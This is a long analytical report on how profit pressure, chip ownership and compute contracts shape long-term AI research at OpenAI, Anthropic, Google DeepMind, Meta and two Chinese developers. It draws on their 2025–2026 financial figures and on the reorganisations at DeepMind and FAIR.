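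In 2024 OpenAI depended heavily on investors, yet it used far more computing power for R&D than for serving customers. By 2025 the two uses were about equal. Profit pressure could explain the change, but so could having many more customers. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the amount available for R&D probably tripled even as its share fell.

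The leaked accounts for 2025 suggest that R&D may have kept a larger share. OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier, $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for delivering its products. R&D made up about 62% of its payments to Microsoft. OpenAI also had other suppliers, which may be why this share differs from Epoch's even split. The higher figure makes it somewhat easier to believe Mark Chen's statement that long-term, foundational research takes up most of OpenAI's compute, but about four-fifths of the R&D compute would still have to go to such research for the statement to be true.

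### MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic in 2025

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used those disclosures to repeat the OpenAI calculation. Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax spent only $141 million on R&D compute over the year studied, and Z.ai only $216 million.

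Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from what the leaders have already tried. MiniMax seems to fit this theory, but a single video model accounted for about 40% of its final training costs. Without its video models, MiniMax's final training share falls to about 12%. Z.ai does not fit the theory at all. The data cover only three companies and have large margins of error, so the theory remains untested.

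The comparison is a reason not to count all compute outside the final runs as long-term research. Z.ai is a small company trying to catch up, and it probably does proportionally less speculative research than OpenAI. Yet it spent nearly the same share of its R&D compute outside final runs. Much of that compute probably went to the ordinary trial and error of making the next model.

Epoch AI later compared all the operating costs of three companies, using listing documents for MiniMax and Z.ai and leaked projections for Anthropic.

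| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Share spent on R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Share spent on compute for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Share spent on staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

The leaked projections for Anthropic imply $6.8 billion of computing costs in 2025. This is close to the $7.3 billion given in its draft prospectus, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

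Z.ai spent the largest share on R&D compute mainly because it had few customers to serve. A company's research share will fall as its products succeed, even if it never cancels a project, so the share is an unreliable measure of its patience with long-term research.

### Cash flow in late 2026

Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.7 billion in the previous quarter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). In November, the company amended its prospectus to include third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports.

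Anthropic's computing costs grew more slowly than its revenue. They were nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, and about $10 billion in the third quarter alone. The company spent about $1.60 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and about 57 cents in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A main cause of the loss was $5 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic obtained through short-term deals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). That capacity cost much more than it would have under multi-year contracts.

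Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is a poor measure of how much cash it needs, because most of the loss came from notes that investors could convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company.

Anthropic had a cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026) reports about another $2.6 billion from operations in the third quarter. That figure is before capital spending, so it does not show that free cash flow was positive. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments rose only from $131.7 billion to about $132 billion that quarter, so other spending seems to have used up most of the $2.6 billion.

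Anthropic itself received about $79.4 billion from its November share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that it raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. Added to its September reserves, the two sums would give Anthropic about $237 billion.

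By contrast, OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, including $19.18 billion for R&D. In December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cited people familiar with OpenAI's finances who said it would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. In February, OpenAI had forecast about $25 billion for 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI gave investors a $600 billion target for computing in February and had raised it to $856 billion by July.

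Even so, OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026). If the forecasts are right, that would last through 2027 without new funding. The more immediate pressure is on its share price. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites two investors who told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking privately. A disappointing quarter could therefore be costly for OpenAI despite its cash.

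Alphabet's cash flow also worsened. In the third quarter it earned $42.3 billion in cash from operations and spent $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). That left a free cash flow of −$9.1 billion, compared with +$24.6 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow would have been negative even without a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine. Alphabet expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital goods in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. Asianet Newsable reports that analysts expected its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027.

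| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Cash flow | About +$2.6 billion from operations in the third quarter | −$45 billion expected for the whole of 2026 | −$9.1 billion after capital spending in the third quarter |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end of September | About $132 billion | More than $100 billion | $265.1 billion |
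| Basis | Prospectus, except cash flow (press report) | Leaks | Published results |

By late 2026, Anthropic was roughly breaking even and Alphabet was spending more than it earned, so the earlier pattern of independent developers consuming cash and integrated firms producing it no longer held. After the listing, Anthropic's reserves were also close to Alphabet's.

Alphabet still had a big advantage. Its operations brought in about 16 times as much cash as Anthropic's in the third quarter. Its free cash flow was negative because it chose to build so much, and it could choose to build less. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so it has fewer large purchases it could postpone, and many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the chips.

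Alphabet was also raising money well before it needed to. It sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, more than four times its cash shortfall. This makes the test from section one weaker than it looked. Alphabet now relies more on outside investors, but it could do without them for years if it built more slowly, so DeepMind may not yet be under much extra pressure.

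OpenAI and Anthropic are both independent and sell similar products, but OpenAI was losing cash quickly and Anthropic was not. If profit pressure matters more than a company's structure, OpenAI should have cut its long-term research more than Anthropic did in 2026.

### What owning chips changes

Google has used its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), since 2015. Alphabet describes its ownership of chips, data centres, research and products as a "full stack approach", though it also uses Nvidia chips and leases some of its data centres.

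One benefit of owning chips is lower cost, because a developer that rents them also pays for the owner's profit. Google's cloud business made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter, or about 36 cents on each dollar. The business also sells software, so the margin on chips alone may be quite different. If it were the same, computing power that a customer rents for $100 million would cost Google about $64 million to provide.

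That saving can disappear when chips are scarce. Suppose DeepMind wants to use the same computing power for a slow research programme. The programme costs Google the full $100 million in lost revenue if a customer is waiting to rent the chips, but little more than the electricity if they would otherwise sit idle. A company that owns its chips can therefore do research most cheaply when demand is weak, and has a strong reason to sell computing power when demand is high.

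Demand for computing capacity was high for most of 2026. The price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google itself was renting capacity from other companies, and its finance chief warned in October that this would reduce profit margins. By December, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental prices, so the shortage may be easing.

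Another benefit is that chip designers and AI researchers can plan together. Researchers can tell the designers which calculations a future model will need most, and can shape the model to suit the chip. This could help a slow research programme that needs unusual hardware, which an outside chipmaker might not build for one customer. But a new chip takes years to design, so the designers have to guess which methods will matter. If they guess that today's methods will continue, the finished chip will make those methods cheaper relative to the alternatives. Joint planning can therefore help a company pursue longer-term research while narrowing the range of that research.

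Independent developers can get some of this benefit too. OpenAI is working on its own AI chip, and Anthropic is a large enough customer that its suppliers have reason to consider its needs.

The last difference is that the owner decides who gets the chips. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, although Epoch AI points out that this share includes serving Google's own Gemini models to business customers. Epoch's guess about DeepMind's share therefore depends partly on how much of the cloud division's computing power runs Gemini.

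Google has already promised much of its future computing capacity to cloud customers, so it cannot easily practise Stein's "winner-picking" by moving chips from them to DeepMind if a research programme looks promising. By the end of September, those customers had signed contracts for another $561 billion of services, CNA reports, more than four years of revenue at the current rate. Google can still build more data centres for DeepMind.

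Meta has no cloud business of comparable size, so it mainly divides its computing power between its AI laboratory and the systems that select posts and advertisements. Outside estimates put the split at about 50–50 in mid-2025. Epoch thinks the laboratory's share has probably grown since then, because Mark Zuckerberg promised it "industry-leading levels of compute".

Alphabet reported a $7.66 billion operating loss for the third quarter in "Alphabet-level activities", mainly because of AI research and development, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). At that rate, the annual loss would be about $31 billion, more than OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025. Investors can see this loss every quarter, so its size could put pressure on Google's researchers, as in Stein's example of Analog Devices.

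### Google's chips at Anthropic

Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors, is also the most valuable outside user of Google's TPUs. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, press reports in October 2025 described a deal giving Anthropic access to up to a million TPUs. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that a later agreement with Google and Broadcom covers about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity between 2027 and 2031. That is nearly twice the power all of OpenAI's data centres used at the end of 2025. Anthropic's October prospectus listed $114.5 billion of commitments to Google.

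Google can supply these chips in more than one way, and each has a different effect on its own research.

| What Google does with a TPU | When Google receives money | Who decides what the chip runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it for DeepMind | Only if the research leads to something it can sell | Google |
| Rents it to Anthropic through its cloud business | Over the length of the contract | Anthropic, until the contract ends |
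| Sells it | When it sells the chip | The buyer, or whoever leases it from the buyer |

Google has done all three. A separate company borrowed about $35 billion, bought some of Google's TPU chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. This arrangement lets Google collect its money early, while Anthropic can pay over several years. Alphabet began reporting revenue from direct TPU sales in 2026, but its finance chief warned that stocking chips to sell would put further pressure on free cash flow.

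Google also owns part of Anthropic, and it was among the companies that bought more shares privately when Anthropic listed. Google benefits if Anthropic succeeds, but its shares carry no votes, so it cannot use them to direct Anthropic's research. Some of the money Google invests returns to it, because Anthropic can spend it on Google's chips. Most of Anthropic's spending no longer depends on Google's money, since customers now pay Anthropic about $17 billion a quarter.

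The arrangement could help or harm long-term research at DeepMind. DeepMind cannot use the TPUs that Anthropic is using, but Anthropic's payments help fund new data centres, and larger orders spread the cost of designing each chip over more units. If Anthropic solved continual learning before DeepMind did, Google would still gain as a shareholder and would probably sell Anthropic more computing power. Google would therefore lose less if DeepMind came second, which might make it less willing to fund the same risky research there.

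The deal gives Anthropic some of the benefits of owning chips without a chip business of its own. Anthropic can use specialised hardware at enormous scale and divide it between experiments and customers as it likes. But the deal also makes Anthropic dependent on a competitor, which it limits by using Amazon's and Nvidia's chips as well.

### Buying control through contracts

A long enough contract can give a renter much of an owner's control. SpaceX originally agreed to provide Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could hardly plan a three-year research programme around that capacity. By contrast, it has leased a data-centre site in Kentucky from TeraWulf for 20 years, which is close to ownership, at least for the building and its power supply.

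By November 2026, Anthropic had commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and some run until 2045. Besides Google, the largest suppliers listed in the October prospectus were SpaceX at $120.5 billion, Amazon at $110 billion and Microsoft at $44.9 billion.

These contracts make Anthropic's choices resemble Google's. Once Anthropic has promised to pay for a chip regardless of use, running an experiment on it adds almost nothing to the bill, but the company gives up the revenue from a customer who could have used the chip instead. Long contracts therefore make long-term research easier to justify when Anthropic has more capacity than customers need, and harder when customers are waiting.

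Anthropic and Google differ mainly in what would happen if demand fell. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments come due within twelve months, according to Galaxus' *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over the year. Its other costs would add about $30 billion at their current rate, leaving a shortfall of roughly $32 billion. Anthropic could cover a shortfall of that size from its cash for several years, though the annual payments may grow. Google would also be left with expensive data centres, but it could pay for them with advertising income.

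Short contracts avoid this risk but cost more, as they did in the third quarter. An independent developer must therefore either pay extra for flexibility or make long commitments that only strong sales can support. Raising a lot of money in advance makes long commitments safer, which is another reason Anthropic's listing may allow it to be more patient.

### What the accounts combine

None of these figures separates long-term research from other research, since an experiment to improve next quarter's coding model and one on a ten-year idea both count as R&D. Anthropic's reported compute expense is broader still because it also includes the computing used to serve customers.

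Two developers could each spend $10 billion on R&D and report identical accounts, even if one gave 5% of it to programmes that will take several product cycles and the other gave 40%. The larger and better-funded developer could also be the one that gives long-term research less priority, so comparing Alphabet's research losses with OpenAI's R&D spending does not show which company gives it more.

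Spending on long-term research can also rise while its share of a growing R&D budget falls. OpenAI's R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. If long-term work had fallen from 20% of the total to 10%, spending on it would still have risen from about $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion. The company could then have truthfully reported spending more than ever on long-term research, even though it had become a much lower priority.

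A record of how much computing power each project received, and the date by which its backers originally expected a result, would largely show how much long-term research a company supports. The company would have to record that date at the start of the project. Otherwise it could describe any successful product as the result of long-term research and leave out the slow projects it stopped.

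## Research decisions at Google and Meta

Neither Google nor Meta publishes how much computing power each research project gets or when its backers expect a result. Outsiders have to rely on which teams the companies funded, moved and closed, and on how people explained those decisions. The explanations come from company statements and from named and anonymous employees, and they often conflict.

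### DeepMind's years of losses

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a four-year-old London company with no product, for about $650 million, according to people familiar with the deal. DeepMind's founders had a ten-year plan to build a program with the thinking power of a rodent, and they accepted Google's offer partly because the money would let them concentrate on research.

The accounts DeepMind files in Britain show what the arrangement cost. The figures for 2017 to 2020 appear in Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, Thomson's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020), and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. Later figures are in DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

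| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | −£302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | −£470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | −£477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | +£44 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | +£113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | +£174 million |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion in the first three of these years, and in 2019 Google waived a loan of £1.1 billion. Alphabet could afford this, since DeepMind's 2019 loss was less than 2% of Alphabet's profit that year. This fits well with Arrow's idea of a large company acting as its own insurer.

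DeepMind's profits since 2020 do not show that its research began to make money, because its revenue is what other Alphabet companies pay it for research and development. Alphabet therefore largely decides whether DeepMind makes a profit. In 2024 DeepMind's revenue fell by £202 million but its profit rose, mainly because other parts of the group charged it less. According to the accounts, Google also promised in writing to support DeepMind for at least another twelve months. Auditors routinely ask for such promises, so this one is little evidence of Google's intentions, but it would not have guaranteed a seven-year programme.

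Hassabis also seems to have been free to turn down work that might have made money. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, a Reuters report, cites an earlier Reuters investigation that found he had worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue. More than 20 people worked on one of these, a project to use AI for financial trading, before it faded away. Anonymous former colleagues said Hassabis's attention was elsewhere, although the markets had also proved difficult to predict. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business.

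### AlphaFold from its start to the Nobel Prize

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that affects what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind began working on the problem in 2016, and Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* dates AlphaFold to 2018. In 2020 the second version dominated CASP, a blind test in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the team, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

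AlphaFold is the best evidence for the view that a profitable parent lengthens research horizons. Google gave away more than 200 million predicted protein structures and earned little from them directly. DeepMind also took a risk by choosing a recent graduate to lead the team. When John Jumper left in June 2026, he wrote that Demis Hassabis had let him lead it six months after he finished his doctorate, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.

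AlphaFold is a weaker test of Google's patience than its reputation suggests, though. DeepMind began working on protein folding only four years before the 2020 result. CASP takes place every two years, so Google had a cheap, independent measure of progress, and the first AlphaFold had already come top in 2018. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Scientific American that DeepMind chose a problem on which it could show success or failure "in a clean way". Even fairly impatient investors can fund a project like that in stages. Continual learning has no equivalent test that everybody accepts. Google was clearly willing to pay for research without a product, but AlphaFold never required it to do so for a decade without results.

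### The Transformer

In 2017, eight Google researchers published the Transformer, a design for language models. Earlier models mostly processed a passage one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words at once and calculates how much each should influence the interpretation of the others, so it runs well on chips that do many calculations in parallel. Almost every large language model now uses some version of it.

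Google used Transformers to improve translation and search, but OpenAI released the first mass-market product built on them, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the general public. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that false answers from a chatbot would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. Some Alphabet leaders have since called the delay a missed opportunity.

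The Transformer came from an effort to improve translation, not from a long-term research bet, and its inventors trained the largest version in three and a half days on eight chips. Google's wealth paid for a large staff with time to explore and permission to publish. *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the story of ChatGPT as partly one of Google researchers sharing a discovery before Google had found the best use for it.

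Xerox had the same trouble with the personal computer, but Google had an additional reason to hesitate. A chatbot that answers questions directly could replace the search results pages on which Google sells advertisements. This threat to existing revenue, known as Arrow's replacement effect, would have discouraged Google but not OpenAI, which had no search business. Google has not publicly confirmed this motive, and the worry about false answers could explain the delay on its own. Either way, being part of a large company helped researchers produce the idea but slowed its use.

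### The merger with Google Brain

ChatGPT changed what Google wanted from its researchers. In April 2023 the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California, and put Hassabis in charge. The combined group began building the Gemini models.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis's Q&A With Big Technology* (Kantrowitz, 2024), Hassabis said that projects such as Gemini needed so many people and so much computing power that it made sense to combine the two laboratories. He added that AI was ready for products, which required "a different setup" from the more exploratory phases of five or ten years earlier. He was describing a move away from pure research at a time when Alphabet had plenty of cash.

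*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous former engineer who said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The merger did not make decisions simple either. *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (Love, Ghaffary and colleagues) cites people familiar with the matter who said that having researchers on two continents complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both.

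Some slow work moved out of the laboratory. Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to discover drugs using methods that grew out of AlphaFold. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic, and in an interview reported in The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, he described a "second workday" for it that starts at about 10pm. In 2025 Isomorphic raised $600 million in a round led by an outside investor, so even a long-term project that Alphabet favoured did not rely on Alphabet alone for funding.

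### What happened to the AlphaFold team

On 29 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The newspaper traced job moves and found that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors during the previous year, and that nearly a quarter of the AlphaFold papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Nolan reports a later count by the hiring-data firm Zeki, which found that 13 of the 29 people it lists as AlphaFold2 authors had left. The two counts cover different groups, so they do not necessarily conflict.

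DeepMind confirmed the reassignments. Some of the researchers now work on Gemini, some on enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, and some at Isomorphic. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, explained that for nine years the strategy had been to give every project a concrete "grand challenge", but "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind is now also building Gemini-powered systems that help scientists with many problems and may eventually automate parts of their work.

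The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* concludes that DeepMind is abandoning the old approach, which goes further than Kohli did. A general system for doing science could easily be a longer and riskier bet than another specialised one. In January 2025, Hassabis told Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize*, that biology still needed specialised systems, though he expected truly general models to take over eventually. Kohli's change of strategy could mean that DeepMind thinks general models are closer to taking over, or that everything at Google now has to run on Gemini.

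One defence of the break-up is that the team had finished its work. Moult called the decision "not surprising". Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group did some of the earlier work that AlphaFold built on, told Scientific American that she would have done the same. Other groups now extend AlphaFold's methods, and the public database is still available. A DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

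Neither Moult nor Marks works for Google, so their view is more persuasive than a company statement. But Moult also said that a "whole string" of related problems remained. Many proteins change shape as they work, for example, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or what will bind to them. DeepMind had finished the problem it chose and could have given the same team a harder one.

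The researchers' next assignments are more informative than the closure itself. The enzyme, genomics and fusion projects do continue slow scientific research, but DeepMind has not said how many of the researchers joined them and how many joined Gemini. The least reassuring case is that of Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Early in 2026, Google moved him and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, to "Code Strike", an internal team assembled to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, Google's most urgent product problem. Both later left for Anthropic.

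Zeki's figures, by contrast, show DeepMind gaining expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science. Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki counts this as a net loss for language models, but that is true only of their share. If two people joined for each one who left, as in Zeki's latest ratio, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. It was probably adding people in both areas, and a specialist's field does not show how long-term their project is.

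### The August 2026 reorganisation

A week after the AlphaFold report, Google announced that Hassabis was giving up daily control of DeepMind. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the official account by Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist and kept Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over both research and Gemini, reporting to Pichai. Pichai wrote that the change would let Google speed up its models and shape the future of science. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu wrote that his main focus was delivering the "Gemini roadmap".

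*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two anonymous people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Two of Reuters' anonymous sources said that he had passed responsibility for Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. If so, the new titles mostly formalised an existing arrangement.

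The effect on long-term research may depend more on who left that day. Dean and Oriol Vinyals, both technical leaders of Gemini, left to start a company. Three anonymous sources told Reuters that staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a Google spokesperson said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

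Dean said on the record that his new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Axios took him to mean that leaving a listed company gave him more room for scientific work. Dean was promoting a startup and had reason to make it sound adventurous. Still, he had spent 27 years at Google, and if rich parent companies give researchers more room for such work, we would expect someone in his position to hold the opposite opinion.

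Other departures are harder to interpret. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. If these companies are under as much commercial pressure as is commonly believed, someone who wanted only to escape it would be unlikely to join them. Current and former staff also mentioned the chance to own shares before a stock-market listing, and frustration at working for a company that had fallen behind.

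Kavukcuoglu also kept his job as Google's chief AI architect, which involves putting Gemini into products. The Financial Times reported that this lets him mediate in disputes over scarce chips, in an interview that Acento published in Spanish as *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*. One of Reuters' sources said managers in the cloud business expected his promotion to ease their arguments with DeepMind about those chips. The arrangement is good for coordination, but the person who speaks for DeepMind's slow programmes when Google divides its chips is also responsible for the products competing with them.

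### Why Google fell behind in coding

Gemini 3 overtook its competitors in November 2025. By August 2026 Google was about six months behind on coding, according to Albergotti, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its planned June release. A Google spokesperson agreed that the company needed to improve at coding and at agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. People disagree about why Google fell behind.

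| Explanation | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| Google was busy protecting search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat | One anonymous DeepMind engineer, in Nolan |
| Chips were scarce and Gemini's leaders disagreed, so coding got too little | Two anonymous sources, in The Business Times |
| Bureaucracy slowed Google's releases | Four anonymous sources, in The Business Times |
| Google deliberately chose other research, such as world models | Outside commentators |

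The first three explanations are compatible, and none of them involves long-term research. Coding was one of the most profitable early uses of AI, so if the engineer is right, Google neglected a method it could have made money from in order to defend an older product. In that case, the laboratory took on the short-term priorities of its profitable parent company.

For coding, at least, profit pressure and a long-term research goal pushed companies in the same direction. An AI system that writes good code can run experiments and help build its successor, so by selling coding tools, Anthropic and OpenAI were earning money from a step towards automated AI research. Google came to the same view. Its co-founder Sergey Brin pushed for more resources for AI that improves itself, according to one of Reuters' sources. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build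 better AI* reports that in November Kavukcuoglu credited that work with Google's recent progress.

The explanation most flattering to Google concerns world models, which simulate the physical world. Alberto, in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, proposes that Hassabis did not believe coding agents would lead to human-level AI and steered Google towards world models instead. On this account, Google withdrew from the race on purpose because its existing business could pay for a different line of research. Alberto calls the idea "informed speculation". Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, made a similar point in a post quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). He wrote that Hassabis considered directions such as world models more important in the long run, even if they mattered less competitively.

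Hassabis told Albergotti in 2025 that Google had trained Gemini on images, sound and video as well as text from the beginning, because assistants and robots need to understand their surroundings. Albergotti thought the choice had slowed Google's start. So Google accepted some delay for the sake of a broader model.

It seems unlikely that Google deliberately gave up on coding, since it moved Jumper to a coding team and Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind staff in April to move faster. If Reuters' sources are right, Hassabis was also no longer running Gemini day to day, so his doubts about coding agents could not easily have set its priorities. Kavukcuoglu denied on the record that Google had ever stopped trying to lead. He had an incentive to deny it either way, but the company's actions support him.

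Google recovered quickly. By November it had released four new Gemini models that competed with Anthropic's best. Kavukcuoglu said Google had made the important investments six or seven months earlier, so the recovery began well before Hassabis stepped back.

The episode does show one advantage of having a rich parent company. Micah Hill-Smith, whose company Artificial Analysis compares AI models, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without it. Google was behind on an important product for months but kept its chips, its customers and most of its staff. An independent developer might have had to raise money while it was behind. Google used that security mainly to catch up on coding, but it could in principle also rely on it if a long-term research project failed.

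### FAIR at Meta

Facebook, as Meta was then called, founded its research laboratory FAIR in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to run it. LeCun said the laboratory's long-term goal was to bring about major advances in AI. The laboratory published most of its work, and its researchers created PyTorch, a free software library that Meta's competitors also use to build models. In early 2023 they produced the first of Meta's Llama language models.

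Meta then moved FAIR closer to its products, as Google did with DeepMind. It transferred many FAIR researchers to a new product group in 2023, and in January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said he was bringing FAIR and that group closer together. Meta also disbanded a small team in 2023 that had used language models to predict protein structures, the Financial Times reported that year. Former members started a company to continue the work. Meta laid this team off while its research was still developing, whereas DeepMind reassigned most of its protein researchers after they had met their goal with AlphaFold, and some of them stayed in science.

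Meta made the larger change in 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed many developers. It paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR became one of the division's four groups. In a leaked August memo, Wang wrote that FAIR's ideas would feed into the large training runs of TBD Lab, the group that builds Meta's main models.

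In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, said publicly that he and members of his team were affected. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

Meta chose to move resources from one kind of research to another after its main model had fallen behind. Lack of money cannot explain the decision, because Meta's free cash flow was still positive and it was offering some researchers enormous pay packages to join TBD Lab. Shareholders could not have forced the decision either, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

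LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company to continue his work on world models. He said publicly that some uses of the research overlapped with Meta's commercial interests but many did not, and that an independent company could pursue them more widely. If Nelson's argument about breadth applies here, Meta may have had less use for LeCun's results than its size suggests, because most of its income comes from advertising.

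LeCun has also said for years that language models alone will not produce human-level intelligence, and he now leads a company that depends on his being right, so he is not a neutral critic of Meta's direction. But Meta employed him for twelve years, and for most of that time his preferred research had no product, so his complaint cannot simply be that the company was impatient.

After the cuts, FAIR remained part of Superintelligence Labs under Rob Fergus, who had helped start it. Under Wang's plan, it supplies ideas for Meta's main models and has much less independence than in 2013. Meta does not publish FAIR's staff numbers or its share of computing power. Zeki's hiring data, which cover Meta as a whole, show that three people joined its research and engineering staff for every one who left in 2025, so Meta was expanding its AI research overall while shrinking the laboratory it had founded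 for long-term work.

### Protection or tolerance

The years before ChatGPT provide little evidence of whether Google and Meta would keep paying for slow research when the same people and chips were badly needed elsewhere. DeepMind and FAIR cost little relative to their parents' profits, and neither parent was losing customers to a rival AI product. Each company could have left long-term research alone because it valued the work or simply because it had no reason to interfere.

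Since then, Meta seems only to have tolerated long-term research. When it fell behind, it cut jobs at FAIR, although it could easily have afforded to keep everyone. Google's record is better. It still supports work on fusion, genomics and robotics, and Isomorphic continues. These programmes probably compete less directly with Gemini for staff and chips than research on a replacement for today's language models would. Google seems to protect long-term research most reliably when that research does not compete with Gemini for resources.

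Competition explains the timing of the cuts better than a need for cash does. DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, many of the moves out of the AlphaFold team and the cuts at FAIR all came before Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in 2026 and before Meta announced its large share sale. DeepMind's research became more focused on products, as one might expect under profit pressure, but the change started too early for Alphabet's new dependence on investors to have caused it.

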